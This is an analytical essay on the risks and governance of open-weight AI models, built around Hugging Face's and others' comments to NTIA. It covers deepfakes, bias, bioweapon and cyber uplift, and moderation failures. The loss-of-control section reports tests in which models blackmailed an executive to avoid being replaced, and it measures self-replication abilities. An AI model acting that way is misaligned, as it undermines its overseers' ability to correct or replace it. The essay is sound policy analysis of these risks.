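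NTIA found opinion divided on political deepfakes. It noted that campaigners in India had used open models to make videos that greeted voters by name and that, according to some accounts after the election, the feared deception hadn't happened. In its best-known American example, robocalls in January 2024 imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The voice was made with a closed tool from ElevenLabs, which then blocked the user. Hugging Face cited the same incident to argue that the marginal risk of open models is less certain for voice cloning than for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). NTIA came to a similar view of political deepfakes generally, and both seem right about the models of 2024.

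### Privacy

Both open and closed models can expose people whose details are in the training data, because models sometimes reproduce those details word for word. Hugging Face said that access to the weights can make attacks that extract the details slightly more effective, but is rarely the most efficient method. It blamed such leaks on poor training and pointed to open projects that had removed personal data beforehand. But the developer of a closed model can respond to a leak by filtering the output or retraining, whereas copies of an open model that contains someone's medical history will keep circulating.

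The other group is the users, and here the company had the better case. It argued that most privacy risks come from services that store what people type. Running a model locally avoids this, as it did for the clinic. But the clinic would lose that advantage if it fine-tuned the model on its patients' letters and published the result, because the new weights might contain pieces of the letters.

In discussing disinformation, Hugging Face cited a randomized trial on persuasion to argue that access to personal information about the target can matter more than the model's capability. If that holds generally, a company's records of years of conversations with its users are more useful to a propagandist than a slightly better model.

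### Bias

Open weights make bias easier to find but harder to correct in every copy of a model. CDT described a study, which Hugging Face also cited, of how language models respond to African American English. The models showed little overt racism when asked about race directly, but GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence when defendants' statements were in African American English. The researchers could run their whole set of tests on the open models but not on GPT-4, because its API gave probabilities for only the five most likely next words.

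NTIA also recognized that a lender or hospital can fine-tune away whatever an open model's developer did to reduce bias, then use the result with little oversight. The same civil rights laws apply to the lender or hospital whichever model it uses. NTIA thought more research was needed to determine whether open models substantially change the risk of bias.

Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, but NTIA quoted that definition at the start of a chapter that also covers discrimination and honest mistakes. A hospital that uses a biased model usually doesn't mean to harm anyone, so there is no attacker whose alternatives an analyst can examine. The analyst has to compare the model with whatever the hospital would otherwise have used, which might be a closed model with the same bias or a doctor with a different bias.

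### Objections to the method

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a lot of harm. Suppose ten image models come out one after another, each raises the number of victims by 7%, and the government acts only when a single release adds at least 10%. The government would never act, even though the number of victims would nearly double (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97). NTIA's comparison with weights already released allows this. The comparison with closed models has a similar weakness, because open models look better when closed developers are careless.

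NTIA partly anticipated the complaint when it wrote that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't justify releasing another, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. There is also a good reason for the moving baseline, since keeping an eleventh model private protects nobody if ten public models already do the same thing.

Comparisons of harm should probably use two baselines. For a decision about one new model, the baseline should be what people can already download. For deciding how much to spend on police and help for victims, or whether openness has been worth it overall, it should be the world before the first open release. By that second baseline, open image models have contributed to a lot of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), even if the latest one adds hardly any.

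A harder problem is that the evidence comes too late. NTIA admitted that most research is done on models that are already out, and that proof of a danger might appear only after release. This happened with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and pornographic versions soon spread. NTIA confirmed the marginal risk 23 months after the release, when the models could no longer be withheld.

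NTIA responded by looking for early warnings, above all in the most advanced closed models, since open models tend to gain similar abilities within months or years. Hugging Face supported this point when it told NTIA that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. The warning is imperfect because regulators can't learn from a filtered closed model how thousands of people will use an unfiltered copy. But it gives them some time, and they can ask the closed model's developer what the model does without its filters.

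In its reply, CDT instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It wanted meaningful evidence of actual marginal risks before any policymaking, and said that the government has traditionally not been free to intervene aggressively without evidence of a particular danger. It also quoted leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, who complained that research on AI's dangers was often "self-referential." This standard is a reasonable way to protect free speech and research from vague fears, but it means that the evidence comes from harm to the first people affected by a new kind of model.

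The six-step framework doesn't settle who should bear that burden. Kapoor and colleagues said that it doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release or account for unforeseen dangers. They also left AI takeover out of their analysis. Waiting for evidence about fake images harmed the victims, but the evidence did arrive. With biological weapons or loss of control over AI, the same kind of evidence could arrive only after a catastrophe.

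## Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

President Biden's executive order defined dual-use foundation models with three examples of the dangers they might pose. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find software flaws and attack them automatically, or escape human control by deceiving people. Hugging Face said very little about any of these dangers to Congress or NTIA.

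### Hugging Face's answers

Delangue's testimony left out biological weapons and loss of control over AI. By the time the company wrote to NTIA in March 2024, the order had named both. NTIA had also asked, in question 2d of its Federal Register notice, for "novel ways that state or non-state actors could use" open weights to create security risks, including threats to infrastructure, public health and defense.

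Hugging Face answered that open weights are "unnecessary for state actor threats," because a state that wanted a foundation model would probably build its own. It added that narrower AI systems are easier to tailor to a particular threat. The rest of the answer covered the cost of disinformation and the general conditions under which a model makes an attack worse. The answer didn't mention pathogens or chemical weapons.

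Hugging Face noted that the developers of StarCoder 2, a model that writes code, had removed known malware from the training data to make the model harder to fine-tune for misuse. It suggested that safety guidelines could cover whether training data includes high-risk topics "such as nuclear devices," and said that existing controls on information should apply in high-risk settings.

Hugging Face mentioned biosecurity once, in a sentence about balancing innovation with security. It cited a *Science* article on protein design as evidence that openness can serve both. In that article, the biologists David Baker and George Church proposed keeping records of the DNA that companies synthesize to order, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence to whoever ordered it. The proposal is sensible, since someone with a harmful design still has to turn it into physical material, but Hugging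 Face didn't describe it or say how much protection it would give.

The comment also skips questions 3d and 6. Question 3d was about how open weights could "support the United States' national security interests" and how they might affect human rights, so the company missed a chance to describe their benefits. Question 6 was about "legal or business issues or effects," such as licenses and competition, so skipping it doesn't indicate the company's view of weapons. The thin reply to 2d is a more serious weakness because the company chose to answer that question but left out the dangers named in the order.

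Hugging Face's claim about states is partly right. Hugging Face supported it with a post by EleutherAI about Yi-34B, a Chinese company's model with much the same design as Meta's Llama. A country whose companies can build such models doesn't need to download anyone's weights. A poorer country might need to, and even a rich one could save money by starting from a model that has already been trained.

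In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave another reason why a state might want open weights. He argued that AI models weren't yet good at sophisticated hacking partly because the most relevant training data, such as working attacks and notes on how people developed them, is mostly secret. An intelligence agency has such data, and once a downloadable model is nearly good enough, the agency could fine-tune it on its own files, which no closed developer would help it do.

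### Existential risk

In September 2023, Hugging Face gave written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The company listed risks including bias, privacy, environmental impact, the treatment of workers who label data, inequality and the concentration of authority, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. It used the word "catastrophic" once, about discriminatory stereotypes in high-stakes uses of AI.

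Some of the company's best-known researchers have explained this choice of priorities. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because they feared losing control of civilization. Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors from an earlier paper on the dangers of language models replied that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from those people and from problems a regulator could act on now, such as exploited workers and undisclosed training data.

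Sasha Luccioni, who led the company's research on energy use and image bias, made a similar argument in a 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*. She called the focus on future existential risks a distraction from harms that people can already measure and reduce. Delangue warned Congress about a few private companies holding too much power.

These are good reasons to work on present harms. A woman who loses a job offer to a biased program has a real complaint today, and blaming the AI is a convenient excuse for the employer. But we can't judge from this how likely a future catastrophe is. Governments regularly prepare for floods and epidemics while dealing with ordinary crime, and some measures, such as outside testing, would help with both kinds of AI risk.

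The company's researchers have raised some concerns about control themselves. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Luccioni and two Hugging Face colleagues, Avijit Ghosh and Giada Pistilli, argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. They wanted a human to keep the final say, and one example they gave was a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people checked other sources before acting.

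That position is hard to reconcile with unrestricted release. The publisher of an open-weight model can recommend human oversight, but a user can still run the model in a loop unsupervised and give it access to a bank account. NTIA also wrote in 2024 that people can deploy open models with more permissions than the developer intended.

### Commenters who looked ahead

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) conceded that the evidence of danger from existing models was weak. In small studies by OpenAI and RAND, people with access to leading language models did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with only a search engine. Even someone with a good plan would still need the skill and equipment to carry it out.

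The center gave several reasons not to find this very reassuring. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, though none of the differences was statistically significant. If GPT-4 made no difference and the five measures were independent, all five would favor it by chance about 3% of the time, or (1/2)⁵. But the same people produced all five scores, so the measures weren't independent and the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure implies. Still, a small study can easily miss a real difference.

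The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also pointed out that nobody had tested models trained specifically on virology papers, or language models combined with biological design tools, which are AI models that work on molecules such as DNA and proteins. Machines that researchers can rent remotely were also taking over more laboratory work, so hands-on skill might become less of an obstacle. The center called current abilities "a poor proxy" for what models would do in the near future.

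Its most telling example was Evo, the model of DNA, RNA and proteins that NTIA later discussed. Evo's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, out of its training data. Less than a month after they released the weights, someone else had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which do infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them to deliver treatments, but the fine-tuning shows how quickly other people can add back what a developer has left out. This weakens Hugging Face's suggestion about high-risk training data, at least where the missing data is easy to find.

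The center wanted policy to focus on the worst case, a model that substantially helps someone create a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. It suggested that the government consider narrow export controls on models with this ability, a much more limited measure than a general restriction on open weights. It also acknowledged that openness has large benefits.

Two advocacy groups were more worried. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive and asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, took a similar position. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) granted that existing systems probably posed no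 catastrophic risk, but argued that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, rule out unexpected ones afterwards, or take back a release.

That last argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights, and a year later someone discovers a technique that makes the model much more capable. The developer could respond if the model were closed, but before publishing the weights, it has to judge correctly whether the model will be safe even with techniques that nobody has invented yet.

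OpenAI (2024) sells access to closed models and, like Hugging Face, had an interest in the outcome, but its comment was fairly favorable to open release. OpenAI said there wasn't yet enough evidence to either rule out catastrophic risk or call it imminent. It recommended that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more test them for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights, and that developers of cheaper models not have to. For an open release, it said the tests should include fine-tuning by a hostile user, since safeguards around the model may not survive.

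### NTIA's findings on weapons

In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" (extra help) on weapons tasks beyond what people could find on the internet. In an endnote, the agency gave a counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold and similar tools can produce information that isn't on the internet, while language models in 2024 mostly repeated or rearranged information that was.

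NTIA also noted that building a weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so information may not be the main obstacle. It expected the risk to grow if developers trained models on specialized weapons-related data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning. The second happened within months, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Tests of knowledge soon produced very different results. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues wrote hard questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got an average of 22% right on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model got 44%.

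In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

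Results from laboratory work have so far been less alarming. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only the internet. The participants spent up to eight weeks on tasks like those involved in producing a virus. About 5% of the people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

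NTIA's statement about uplift is therefore out of date on planning and expert knowledge. Its point about practical skill has held up better, although Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at teaching such skills. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was right that the models of early 2024 were a poor guide to later ones. The commenters who relied on the absence of evidence, including Stanford HAI, described the research correctly, but within about a year better models had replaced the ones studied.

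### Cyberattacks

NTIA concluded that the marginal risk of open weights for hacking "remains unclear." It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords. Its evidence was shaky, since it wrote in the main text that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, but wrote in an endnote about the same incident that the model had helped.

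The agency also described benefits for defenders, who can look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. A hospital or bank can run an open model on sensitive security records without sending them to another company. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body that helps protect such organizations, went further in its own comment, saying that responsibly developed open models are likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse overall than models the public can't audit.

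The government security agency largely agreed with Hugging Face. But it had separated harms that the user doesn't want, such as a flaw in a power company's chatbot, from other harms, and its argument is strongest for the unwanted ones. Outside scrutiny can help the power company fix its chatbot, but does little about a criminal who chose the model because it writes malware. Withers drew a similar distinction between AI and ordinary open-source software. People can read published code to find and repair a bug, but a neural network's weights are numbers that nobody can read in that way. With AI, the danger may also come from the model working exactly as its user intended.

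Models have since become much better at hacking. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British government's AI Security Institute reported that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete some tasks requiring a human expert's experience.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. In April 2026, the company withheld a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It first gave access to a limited group of companies and software maintainers so they could fix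 the flaws.

The attack by the Chinese group is good evidence for what Hugging Face told NTIA, since the hackers used a closed American model even though China has excellent open ones. There was already a similar case in 2024. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and stop several state-linked groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and NTIA inferred that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

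The same two cases also support OpenAI's argument for closed models. Both companies noticed the hackers, studied their methods and closed their accounts. OpenAI said it couldn't have done this if the groups had been running the model on their own machines. So states don't need open weights to carry out cyberattacks, but they become much harder to monitor if they switch from a closed model to an open one.

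The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview also depended on control over the weights. OpenAI had suggested in 2024 that developers of dangerous models could warn operators of critical infrastructure, or give them early access, before a wide release. A developer that plans to eventually publish the weights can do this too, if it waits long enough for defenders to act. If it publishes them on the first day, attackers get the model at the same time as defenders and need only one unpatched computer.

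NTIA's word "unclear" no longer describes what the models can do, though it was fair in 2024. The contribution of open weights is still hard to measure, because skilled attackers can choose from several good models and rarely disclose which one they used.

### Loss of control

The executive order named the evasion of human control as one of its three examples, but NTIA dealt with it mainly in an endnote, where it called the risk "as-yet speculative." The agency reasoned that AI agents couldn't yet do complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and that people gave them few permissions. It said the work was at too early a stage for it to discuss the risk in more depth.

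Both of its reasons have weakened. Leading agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many users let them run commands, browse the web and change files with little supervision. The AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, although the institute thought models were unlikely to copy themselves under real conditions.

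Loss of control depends on whether a model would act against the wishes of the people in charge, as well as on its abilities. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models in a fictional company. In one test, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models blackmailed the executive in most trials. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, did so in 79% of trials, and Claude Opus 4, a closed model, in 96%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

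Open weights both reduce and increase this risk. Researchers can examine the inside of an open model for signs of deception without asking the developer, a benefit Hugging Face could have claimed in its answer to NTIA. But if an open model starts to behave dangerously, nobody can shut down thousands of separate copies the way a developer can shut down a closed model's service. Calling the outcome "speculative" is still defensible, because nobody has yet shown an AI system escaping human control and causing a disaster. The word no longer fits the component abilities and behavior, which researchers have measured.

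### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it ran the kind of test it had recommended to NTIA. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

OpenAI researchers assumed that a capable attacker would get the weights and tried to act as that attacker would. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks relevant to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared its results with those of other models.

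Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with existing open models, the altered gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

This is a much better basis for a release than testing the version of a model trained to refuse harmful requests and hoping that nobody changes it. It also answers part of MIRI's objection, because the developer looks for hidden abilities before the release rather than after. Because the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the experiment or try to get a stronger result, which they couldn't do with o3.

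The tests still have limits. OpenAI's researchers could try only the methods known in 2025, but attackers can keep improving theirs as long as copies of the model exist. The hostile training covered biology and hacking but not loss of control. The comparison with existing open models has the same weakness as NTIA's moving baseline. The tests were also voluntary. OpenAI had the money and expertise to attack its own model thoroughly, and a smaller developer may have neither.

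### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives governments and defenders time to prepare. NTIA relied on this delay when it proposed to watch the best closed models for early signs of danger. It asked commenters how long the delay was and collected their estimates in an endnote.

| Commenter | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|
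| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year |
| Stability AI | About 8 to 10 months for GPT-3.5, and shrinking |
| Databricks | Not far behind, and possibly closing |
| Hugging Face | No figure: "Timelines vary" |

Stability AI compared its recent figures with a delay of about 28 months between GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. The comparison exaggerates how quickly the gap was closing, because an open model as good as GPT-2 was available within nine months of GPT-2's announcement, when OpenAI published the full model.

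Withers thought the gap might widen instead. Training costs were heading above $1 billion, the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, and good training data was becoming scarce and private. Closed developers were also selling smaller, cheaper models, which removed one of the main reasons to use open ones. He noted that Mistral, a French company known for open models, had not released the weights of its newest and largest model.

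The gap didn't widen, although those were reasonable arguments. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they remain some months behind the best closed ones.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ because they depend on the tests used. An open model may match a closed one on school mathematics but fall well short on a long programming job. The estimates also usually compare models that the public can use. Companies keep stronger models for themselves or a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so open models are further behind the most capable systems than these estimates suggest.

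In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put extra safeguards on their best models because of what those models might do in biology. If open models trail the best closed models by no more than about eight months, people could download a model with roughly similar general ability by early 2026, and a determined user could remove any safeguards on it. General benchmarks can't show whether such open models would be equally good at biology.

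It also leaves little time for the approach NTIA preferred, in which the government watches closed models and acts if the danger grows. NTIA took nine months after the executive order to produce its report, which imposed no restrictions. If the government noticed a dangerous new ability in a closed model and began a similar inquiry, a downloadable model would probably have the same ability before the inquiry ended.

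## Controls before and after weights are released

In its comments to NTIA, Hugging Face proposed a series of controls as an alternative to restricting release, starting with the training data and ending with removing a model from the platform. The early controls work before anyone has the weights, but the later ones work only on people who get their models from a site that enforces rules and who don't already have a copy.

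### Filtering the training data

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. This training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals cheaply. Hugging Face told NTIA that this kind of training makes misuse harder but has limited robustness. NTIA pointed out that anyone who removes the safeguards can then distribute the altered model to others.

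Filtering training data limits what a model learns. StarCoder 2's developers removed malware from its training data, for example, so an attacker can't recover that knowledge just by disabling the model's refusals. The attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Someone did this with Evo, a biology model, within a month because the virus data was easy to get.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which a software filter had removed text relevant to biological weapons. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this much longer than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous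 information in the request itself, so giving a filtered model a search engine makes it less safe.

This is better evidence for filtering training data than anything Hugging Face gave NTIA. It suggests that filtering works best when the missing knowledge is specialized and an attacker would need a lot of it. Filtering does less against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because anyone can find pornography to train on. Only the original developer can filter the data, and only before training, so a platform that receives the finished model can't.

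Hugging Face also mentioned two ways of protecting the weights. Some researchers are trying to build models that are hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes, and others have proposed encrypting weights so that only authorized users can run them. Hugging Face acknowledged that nobody had deployed weight encryption widely.

### Model cards and governance cards

Hugging Face told NTIA that it encourages thorough documentation for everything on its platform and requires it for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. It also wanted developers to keep their documentation up to date and to disclose biases and vulnerabilities as people find them.

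A model card can prevent honest mistakes. If the developer writes in the card that it tested a medical model only on adults, a children's clinic knows to choose another model or run its own tests. A governance card like BigCode's is more useful to an auditor than to a clinic.

The weakness of the 10,000 threshold is that a model can spread widely before the requirement applies. A model built to make fake nudes of one woman can seriously harm her after only a dozen downloads.

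Requiring a model card doesn't make it informative. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined cards across Hugging Face's platform. Most of the popular models had one, but developers filled in the section on training much more consistently than those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A reader worried about safety most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation.

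Documentation does not stop people who intend harm, and they can use it too. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) found posts on Hugging Face that, much like good test results, compared "undressing" tools by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

### Licenses

Developers can release a model under a license that forbids certain uses. Hugging Face gave NTIA the example of OpenRAIL, a family of licenses that let people use and modify a model but prohibit specific uses. Anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions. Other licenses are narrower. The Canadian AI company Cohere released its Command-R model for research only.

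A license restrains people who have something to lose by breaking it. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms, and a company that wants customers won't build its product on a model it has no right to sell. Someone making fake nudes under a false name has no such reason to comply. NTIA wrote that license restrictions "can be hard to enforce." The developer would have to learn about the violation, identify the person and sue, possibly in another country. Hugging Face acknowledged in its comment that developers are less able to monitor compliance when people run a model on their own machines.

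### Gating

For some gated models, a person reviews each access request, while others only require users to click to accept conditions. Hugging Face said gated repositories "conveniently balance" easy access for legitimate researchers with a limited release of the weights. Researchers may also have to sign an agreement not to pass the weights on.

How well a gate restricts access depends on which kind the developer chooses. Hugging Face thought that models for sensitive tasks should go to a more specific group of people. One example was StarPII, which BigCode trained to find personal data so that it could be removed from training data. The same model could help someone collect personal data, so it makes sense to ask who wants it and why. By contrast, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a model on the platform that had its safeguards removed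 and a gate that let in anyone who accepted the conditions.

Even if a developer carefully screens who can download a model, one approved user can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Gating access still gives the developer a record of who requested the model, so the developer can warn them if the model turns out to be faulty.

In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face described a stronger option called a trusted research environment. Researchers get full access to the model inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can't copy files out of. HathiTrust, a library of digitized books, already gives researchers access to its collection this way. Hugging Face warned that adapting such an environment to each project takes a lot of computing power and staff time. The environment would stop most leaks, but it is a way to study weights that the developer hasn't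 released, as is the secure access for auditors that Casper and colleagues proposed.

### Content rules

A week before Delangue testified to Congress, Hugging Face announced a new content policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a core value, including consent to how a model represents a person's identity. The company preferred to let users and model owners resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary."

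In its NTIA comment, Hugging Face explained that such rules apply to the model rather than to each use of it. The company can't see what people do with a downloaded file, so it has to judge what the model is for. It said its past decisions had depended on a model's design, data, documentation and governance as well as test results, because tests can miss social context.

Hugging Face named only one model, GPT-4chan, as an example of enforcement. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, created it in 2022 by fine-tuning an open language model on posts from 4chan's politics forum, and it produced a lot of abuse. Hugging Face disabled downloads but left the model's page up. The case was easy to judge because the model's name and training data made clear what it would do.

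Hugging Face's policy is harder to apply to models without safeguards. Stokel-Walker reported that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that answers every request isn't necessarily designed to do either. Researchers have good reasons to want such a model, as OpenAI did for its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

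In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other models whose publishers described them in similar terms, and didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why. If the company decides by name and description, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing less explicit ones.

### Removal and the copies that remain

A platform can delete a file it hosts, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA wrote that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them, and that once users have downloaded weights from a site such as Hugging Face, they can share them by other means. It cited Hugging Face's comment, in which the company said that people can share weights directly with each other, through platforms, or by torrent.

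A torrent has no central host. Each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, so the file stays available as long as somebody with a complete copy is online. NTIA cited Mixtral 8x7B, which its developer, Mistral, released by torrent. Hugging Face, which cited Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, told NTIA that torrents don't let the publisher update information about a model, and that corrections and removals after such a release have to depend on other channels.

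NTIA wrote that once an open model has a dangerous capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability from the open models in circulation. Deleting the model's original page would not remove the versions people had already copied, fine-tuned or merged with other models.

NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal demands such as takedown requests have a better chance of working. This doesn't help with the small files that people use to make fake nudes of someone they know.

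Many of those files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which contain a set of changes to a model rather than a whole model. Suppose one part of an image generator is a grid of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. A LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

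If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. These numbers are quick to train, and the resulting file is easy to store, rename and send. The file is useless without the original model, but millions of people can legally download that model.

### Models of real people

Civitai, another site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Before and after the ban, users organized on Discord to save copies, and uploaded many to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 there that July, mostly of female celebrities. Around the same time, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the names, descriptions and tags of thousands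 of models on the two sites. It found that 96% of the deepfake models targeted women and that many showed signs of being meant for nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII).

The uploaders gave the models names such as "Test model," so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name wouldn't find them. Users found them through a separate website, where they could look up a deleted Civitai model and follow a link to its new page. The models were therefore still available after the ban, and Hugging Face was paying to store them.

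Hugging Face might have caught many of these copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. It told NTIA that it had used a hash to check whether two models were identical. Civitai also identified its models by hash, and two University of Zurich researchers gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the hashes of the deleted models. Hugging Face could have compared a list like that with the files on its own servers. Uploaders could have avoided a match by changing a single number in each file, but they would have had to change thousands of files.

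The company's rules were also weaker than its comment suggested. In March 2024 it told NTIA that it had limited the use of models "trained to reproduce a person's voice or likeness without their consent." In 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that explicitly banned models of real people. The policy did ban sexual content made without explicit consent, but a model of an actress produces such content only when a user prompts it to.

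That ambiguity doesn't excuse what Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported a week later: dozens of models whose file names showed they were for making pornography of particular celebrities. One depicted an actress who looked like a teenager, and had been on the platform for almost five months. A spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent the models' addresses, Hugging Face removed some and left others. It didn't ban the few users who had uploaded much of the material, though banning them might have been the quickest way to slow the uploads.

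Reporting a model can also draw attention to the file a victim wants removed. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report about a model opens a public discussion. A woman who finds a model of herself can email the company instead of using the report button.

### Tools that run on Hugging Face's computers

People can also use image models on Hugging Face without downloading anything. The company hosts more than a million small web apps, called Spaces, that other people write. A user uploads a photograph, types what to change and gets the result in the browser. The model runs on computers that Hugging Face provides, so the usual objection that nobody can control a downloaded copy doesn't apply.

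Bouchaud and Semenzin collected nearly 500 popular Spaces for making or editing images and video, and used a language model to search their code for signs of moderation. About 3% checked the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. They also tested nine models behind highly ranked image-editing Spaces with the same plain six-word request to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

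For the third test, the researchers published Spaces that looked like ordinary image editors but only returned an error message. In a week, they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They found that 73% (about 790) were sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) involved a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests showed a recognizable public figure.

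Bouchaud and Semenzin called 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but that isn't certain. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing about who sent each request. People who got an error might well have reworded the request and tried again, so a few persistent users could account for a large share of the total. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, 53 requests involving minors in one week, on apps nobody had promoted, is a serious finding however many people sent them.

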